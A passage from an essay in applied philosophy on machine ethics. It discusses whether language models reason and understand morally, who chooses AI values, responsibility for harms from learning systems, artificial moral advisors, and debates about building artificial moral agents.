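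If Haidt is right, people also invent reasons for verdicts they have already reached, so this failing does not by itself make a machine worse than a person. But it does mean testers can't check a machine for prejudice just by reading its arguments. They also have to change the details of a case and see whether the verdict changes. For example, advice about treatment should usually stay the same if only the patient's nationality changes, but it should change if the patient refuses treatment.

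Rewording a moral question can change a model's advice. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested several models from 2024 in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) and found that most leaned towards answering "no". A model might say no when a user asks whether to report a colleague, and also say no when the user asks whether to keep quiet. The models also preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. Newer models may be more consistent, but a machine whose advice changes with the wording is giving arbitrary verdicts in the sense that worried Gabriels, however good its arguments are.

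In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish between giving appropriate answers and giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. The second is harder to test because a model may be imitating moral reasoning from its training data. By 2026, language models clearly meet Gabriels's demand that AI "learn to argue" if that means producing arguments. If the arguments must also be the reason for the verdicts, whether models meet the demand probably varies with the model and the kind of case.

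### Would it understand?

Some philosophers would deny that a machine understands morality even if it passed all these tests. Moral understanding means grasping why an act is right or wrong well enough to give the reasons and apply them to new cases.

In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) bases his doubt on how people learn from examples. Any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules. A girl who hears that it was wrong to hit her brother could conclude that it is wrong to hit brothers on Tuesdays. She doesn't, because she knows what being hit feels like and can read her father's tone of voice. Graff's key premise is that moral learners need this shared background of reactions and habits, which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a form of life. Neural networks lack it, and they sometimes generalise in ways that strike people as absurd.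 For example, altering a photo of a panda in a way that means nothing to a human viewer can make a network classify the animal as a gibbon.

Graff accepts that a network could in principle learn to do the right thing often enough. But he argues that we would have little reason to trust it in new situations, because we could not tell whether it had understood the examples. When we correct a person, we can explain what was wrong, offer an analogy and see whether the person understands. Graff argues that we can only retrain a network on more cases.

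This describes Delphi better than it describes current language models. Graff assumes that the network learns from bare labels such as "this act is wrong", but language models also learn from text that gives reasons, and a user can offer them an analogy or ask them to imagine another person's position. However, a model trained on human conversation will readily talk like someone who has learned from a correction. Its reply is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and testers have to check how it handles the next case.

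Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, makes a more radical argument that would apply even to a machine that never gave a bad answer. In his example, Adam has to decide whether doctors should keep trying to save his father, who is in a coma and whose organs could save three people if they stop. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, follows its advice and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks this is foolish, although nobody would object to Adam using an app to calculate mortgage payments.

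The key premise is that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that a calculation does not. Anyone could work out the mortgage, but Adam has to make this decision himself, and any remorse will be his. The force of good moral advice likewise depends on the life of the person who gives it, so the same sentence can be profound from someone wise and banal on a tea towel. A machine has no such life and cannot feel remorse. Sparrow concludes that no collection of moral statements, from textbooks or surveys, could teach a machine to be ethical.

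Gogoshin's reply, *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (2023), changes the story. Adam now has an AI companion, Hal, that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam can't decide, time is short, and no other person knew his father as well as he did. Asking Hal what fits Adam's values and his father's no longer seems foolish, and Adam remains responsible for the decision. Gogoshin adds that most wrongdoing comes from weakness, selfishness or inattention rather than ignorance, and that a machine might follow its own moral advice more reliably than people do. It might also detect what matters morally without being capable of remorse. Someone who reads the tea towel can still think about its message and decide to live by it.

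The Hal example shows that a machine can give useful moral advice, but not that it can judge morally. If Adam were cruel, Hal's prediction of what suits him would be cruel too, and Gogoshin concedes that Hal may have no values of its own. The tea towel example is the better objection. Sparrow may be right that a machine lacks moral authority, but people can assess an argument without knowing who made it, as Dillion's participants did when they rated the model's advice. Sparrow's premise therefore does not rule out the good arguments that Gabriels asks for.

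Génova and colleagues also argue that being ethical requires more than correct behaviour. For them, it includes thinking critically about which goals are worth pursuing and responding to each person as unique, which no fixed procedure can capture. They accept that robots may learn to do the right thing, so their conclusion is mainly about full ethical agents, while the claims in Gabriels's column can be tested on machines that already exist.

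### Who chooses the values?

Finally, Gabriels argued that the definition of morality used in training will determine the machine's judgement. She wrote that the right act is the one with the best reasons, giving equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. That definition is itself disputed, since many people think they may put their own children first. Her definition is also hard to reconcile with her objection to self-driving cars that simply save as many people as possible.

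Developers now write such choices down. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a long document that describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training. Claude uses it to help produce training data, for example by writing responses that fit the document and ranking possible answers.

The constitution does not commit Claude to utilitarianism or any other single theory, and it treats many moral questions as open. It mostly explains reasons instead of listing rules, though it includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping people make weapons capable of mass casualties. When values conflict, it generally ranks safety, which includes not undermining human oversight of AI, above Claude's other ethical commitments.

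This largely confirms Gabriels's point about choices, but "determine" is too strong. Anthropic decided what the document includes and what takes priority, and another company could decide differently. Suppose a user asks how to keep a diagnosis from a frail parent. A model trained to put honesty first may refuse to help, while one trained to put comfort first may suggest a cover story. But no document settles every case. The model also learns from an enormous amount of other text, and it has to weigh general values in situations the developers never considered.

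Developers can share the choice with the public, as Gabriels recommended in her JAXenter interview. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. The resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and the researchers trained a model on it. The organisers still had to decide whom to ask and how to turn the votes into training data.

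## Who answers for what a machine does, and which moral decisions should people keep?

Gabriels thinks that developers who choose the values a machine works with have to answer for the results, and she applies the same reasoning to products whose makers never thought about morality. She defended this view with two examples in the second part of her interview with Innovation Origins, in December 2019.

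### Soap and crash-test dummies

The interviewer brought up a case from the book, a soap dispenser in a public toilet that gave dark-skinned people no soap because its sensor did not recognise their skin, and asked whether this was a matter of ethics or "just plain stupidity". Gabriels answered that a designer makes moral choices as well as functional ones. Whoever built the dispenser had one type of user in mind and did not test it on others, although everyone uses public toilets. She uses the example to show that an ordinary technical decision can disadvantage some people.

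The interviewer kept objecting that nobody had done it on purpose. Gabriels agreed, but called this "a bit of a weak argument" and turned to car safety. The first crash-test dummy modelled on an average European woman dates from 2014, she said, although women have less muscle in the neck and upper body and get whiplash more easily. The makers could also say that they meant no harm, but by treating one kind of body as the norm, they had left half the population less well protected. Gabriels accepted that deliberate racism is different from thoughtlessness, but argued that thoughtless designers are still responsible.

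Her argument can be set out like this:

1. Designers decide whom a product is for and whom they test it on, and these decisions can harm people.
2. Designers have the power to decide differently, and users mostly do not.
3. People who can prevent a harm are responsible for it if they should have foreseen it and did not take reasonable care, even if they never intended it.
4. So designers are responsible for harms of this kind.

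For the second premise, Gabriels pointed to "distraction by design", or building products that hold people's attention by exploiting their mental weaknesses. A user can put the phone away, but only the company can remove the endless scrolling. She did not state the third premise in this form, and the words about foresight are not hers, but her examples depend on them. An afternoon of testing with a few more people would have exposed the fault in the soap dispenser, so "it wasn't on purpose" is a weak excuse.

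### When nobody could have known

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts. This works well enough for ordinary products. If someone burns down the house while using a candle normally, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. But a machine that keeps learning after its sale may be beyond the control of both its user and its manufacturer.

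One of his cases is an imaginary version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts how it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops through the flat and injures a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

Whether a harm was predictable depends largely on how we describe it. Hardly anyone would predict that the robot would start galloping to save its battery, but anyone could predict that a toy that changes its own gait might run into a child. The manufacturer could have limited its speed. Similarly, Matthias's learning lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The engineers cannot know whom the lift will strand, but they can set a maximum waiting time. Matthias conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

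This reply appeals to negligence, and it covers many failures of current AI. The Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025) lists several that developers already know about: systems do badly when the world differs from their training data, the data contain old prejudices, and chatbots make things up. Developers therefore have a duty to watch for these failures, even if they can't predict each one. A commentary in Lawfare favours negligence law for a reason Gabriels would probably like. Negligence law focuses on the people who built the system, whereas rules about unsafe products let engineers distance themselves from the harm.

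But negligence cannot cover every accident. If knowing that someone might get hurt counted as foresight, every accident would be foreseeable. Suppose the manufacturer limited the robot's speed, padded its body and tested it with many families, but it still hurt a child in a way no tester had seen. The manufacturer took reasonable care, so the third premise no longer applies.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), would still expect an answer from the people involved. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, because he caused the death and anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against such accidents. With a self-driving lorry, many people may owe such an explanation, including programmers, testers, compliance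 officers and users. Kiener therefore thinks there is too much responsibility, rather than too little as Matthias holds. The result may feel much the same to the parents if everyone they ask refers them to somebody else.

Hedlund and Persson (2024), in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?*, discuss a different proposal, which bases responsibility on supervision instead of full control. Developers train and maintain a system somewhat as parents bring up a small child, so they can be responsible for it without being able to predict everything it does. The comparison supports a duty to keep watching the system and to repair any harm it causes. It is a less convincing reason to blame developers, since we don't blame careful parents for everything their children do.

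Matthias's responsibility gap therefore shrinks a good deal, but some of it remains. Careful developers may have a duty to explain and repair a harm that nobody could have foreseen, without deserving blame for it. Gabriels's treatment of unintended harm supports the reply from negligence, and it also fits shared responsibility, since she holds both engineers and their clients responsible. But her two examples concern failures that somebody should have foreseen, so they do not show that designers are to blame for harms that nobody could have foreseen.

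Her view handles another of Matthias's cases better than his own does. In this case, a program looks for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm, because the programmer had done the best anyone could. But the designers foresaw that the program would tell some healthy people they had cancer, and they chose this over missing tumours. That was probably the right choice, but it was a moral one, and they should be ready to defend it.

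### Courses, oaths and the right to refuse

Gabriels's main practical proposal is ethics by design. In late 2020 she told Maastricht University that the Dutch coronavirus tracing app was a good example, because citizens and ethicists took part from the beginning and the conflict between privacy and public health was explicit. In the university's earlier interview about the book, she took her bad example from the former Apple engineer Tony Fadell. He noticed his children constantly checking their phones at dinner, and realised that he and his colleagues had designed for people like themselves, in their twenties and without children.

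She also wants compulsory ethics courses for future engineers, and expects them to become normal, as they did in medicine. Courses should help with failures like the soap dispenser, where nobody thought about the problem. They will do less about distraction by design, because those designers know what they are doing. Gabriels describes them sitting around a desk, working out how to make a product as distracting as possible. Outside pressure matters more for them, such as the broad public debate on moral guidelines that she called for in 2019, or her suggestion that companies should have to publish how accurate their products are.

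According to Maastricht University, Gabriels also proposes in the book that designers take a version of the Hippocratic oath and promise to do no harm. The obvious objection is that nobody would enforce it. A doctor who betrays patients can lose the licence to practise, but most software developers don't need a licence. The promise is also hard to keep literally. The designers of the lung cancer program, for example, could only choose between harms.

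Individual designers also follow company orders. An engineer who refuses to build something may lose their job, and the company can give the work to someone else. Gabriels partly answers this by naming clients as responsible too. If responsibility grows with power, as her comparison of designers and users suggests, managers and clients are often more responsible than engineers. An airport that orders a thousand soap dispensers can insist on proof that they work for everyone, while a junior engineer can only ask for more time to test.

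Four years later, in a short essay in the 2023 KVAB report, she looked at what users can do. The essay begins with the news that a Belgian grid operator was, for the first time, taking someone to court who had refused a smart electricity meter. She says she does not know the facts of the case. People already resist technology in many ways. Some attach their activity tracker to a pet. An Italian company sells knitwear with patterns that confuse facial recognition cameras, and artists use a program called Nightshade to spoil their pictures as training material for image generators.

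Gabriels argues that a right to refuse certain kinds of AI in public infrastructure deserves more attention, and compares it with the right to refuse unsafe work and the right to strike. She ends by asking what form such a right could and should take. One difficulty is that people can refuse only if there is an alternative. A benefits office that uses AI to assess claims would have to keep enough officials who can assess claims without it, and everyone would pay for those officials. That may be worth the money for a decision about someone's income, but less so for an electricity meter.

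### Advice from a machine

Gabriels supports handing some work to machines. In the late-2020 interview she said that algorithms were already helping doctors in some Belgian hospitals diagnose breast cancer, and that one day they would be so accurate that "it would be immoral not to use" them. Patients could still have a right to refuse if the duty to use the algorithms falls on hospitals. Her remark is about finding tumours, where later tests can show whether the program was right, so it does not imply that a program should decide whether a frail woman of ninety has surgery.

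Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose software that would help with moral choices but leave the decision to the user. They think people often fall short of their own standards. For example, a shopper who cares about animals may not have time to find out how the hens lived, and someone who believes in equality may still be swayed by racial bias.

An artificial moral advisor would need to know the user's values. The user could state them, or the software could work out a set of rules from the user's answers to questions about various situations. The advisor would then gather the relevant facts, rank the options by how well they fit those values, and present the list. The user could accept the advice, ignore it or reconsider. For example, a strict utilitarian might learn that she ought to give half her income to charity. She could then decide to give a third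 instead, or to stop being a strict utilitarian.

This design avoids one of Gabriels's objections to moral machines, since the developers do not have to decide which ethical theory is correct. But the software would give cruel advice to a cruel user, so Giubilini and Savulescu want moral experts to help set some basic filters, which might stop it from ever recommending killing or stealing. They accept that the filters would give the wrong answer in rare cases. Developers would still choose some of the values, as they already do with language models.

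The proposal works best when the user's values are clear and only the facts are missing. The daughter of the ninety-year-old may have all the facts and still not know how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. Software can ask her questions about this, but if it infers a rule from hesitant answers, the ranking will look more definite than her values are.

Gabriels discussed this proposal in her VUB lecture on artificial moral agents. The announcement includes the question of how realistic it is that AI will assist our moral judgement, but not her conclusions.

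People who use machines for moral advice may get worse at judging for themselves. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, call this moral deskilling and compare it to losing your sense of direction by always relying on satellite navigation. They distinguish between deferring to someone and being inspired by them. If a friend tells you that it is raining, you rely on the friend, but if the friend points at the window, you see the rain for yourself. An advisor that only issues recommendations encourages deference, and users who lose access to it are no better at judging than before. Landes and colleagues prefer a Socratic advisor, which asks questions and lets users reach their own conclusions. Gabriels sees human ethicists in a similar way. "Don't come to us for the truth!" she told Maastricht University, adding that ethicists can teach people how to reflect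 together.

Landes and colleagues cite the research on navigation and a study in which professional Go players improved after observing how AI programs play. Together, these findings suggest that the effect depends on whether people study what the machine does or just follow it, but neither shows what happens to moral judgement. A Socratic advisor also takes time, which the shopper in front of the eggs does not have. She loses little by deferring to a machine about hens, but the daughter has good reason to want the advisor's questions.

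### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

An artificial moral agent would go further and act on its own moral judgement. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) found none of researchers' reasons for building one good enough. They accept that robots will increasingly work where lives are at stake, but deny that such robots need to reason about morality. The program Corti, for example, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack in the caller's speech and breathing, but the human operator makes the decision. The cancer software Gabriels mentioned works in much the same way.

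Some researchers argue that robots need moral reasoning to avoid hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that we make dangerous machines safe by adding guards or restricting their use, as when we cover a lawnmower's blades or keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They also worry about deskilling, and have proposed a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines* (2020), answered that the question is too general, and that we should ask which kind of artificial moral agent would be acceptable, in which setting and for what purpose. One of their examples, reported by Sison and Redín in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (2021), is a self-driving car in an emergency, when a human has no time to take over. Sison and Redín object that people still choose whether to allow such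 cars on the road, and could require human control by law. That is true, but requiring human control would also lead to deaths wherever the software brakes sooner than a person would.

A car can brake without moral reasoning. Formosa and Ryan imagine a more sophisticated car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it has to hit someone, swerves towards the smaller group because this maximises happiness. But engineers could program the same manoeuvre without mentioning happiness, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins could then call it a safety feature. The two sides disagree partly about what to call it. Under either label, the engineers chose the rule and have to answer for it.

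The disagreement is more serious for a robot in someone's home. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe an elderly man who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. It is unclear whether fetching it would be a misuse of the robot, and they take this as a reason not to let robots police their users. But a robot that fetches whatever people ask for also follows a policy that its makers chose. They could instead let the man set a limit in advance, so that he makes the moral decision and the robot only carries it out. This supports Formosa and Ryan's case-by-case approach over a general moratorium. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are still right that the burden of proof lies with the builders. Before selling a robot that weighs the man's health against his wishes, a company should show that this works better than asking him.
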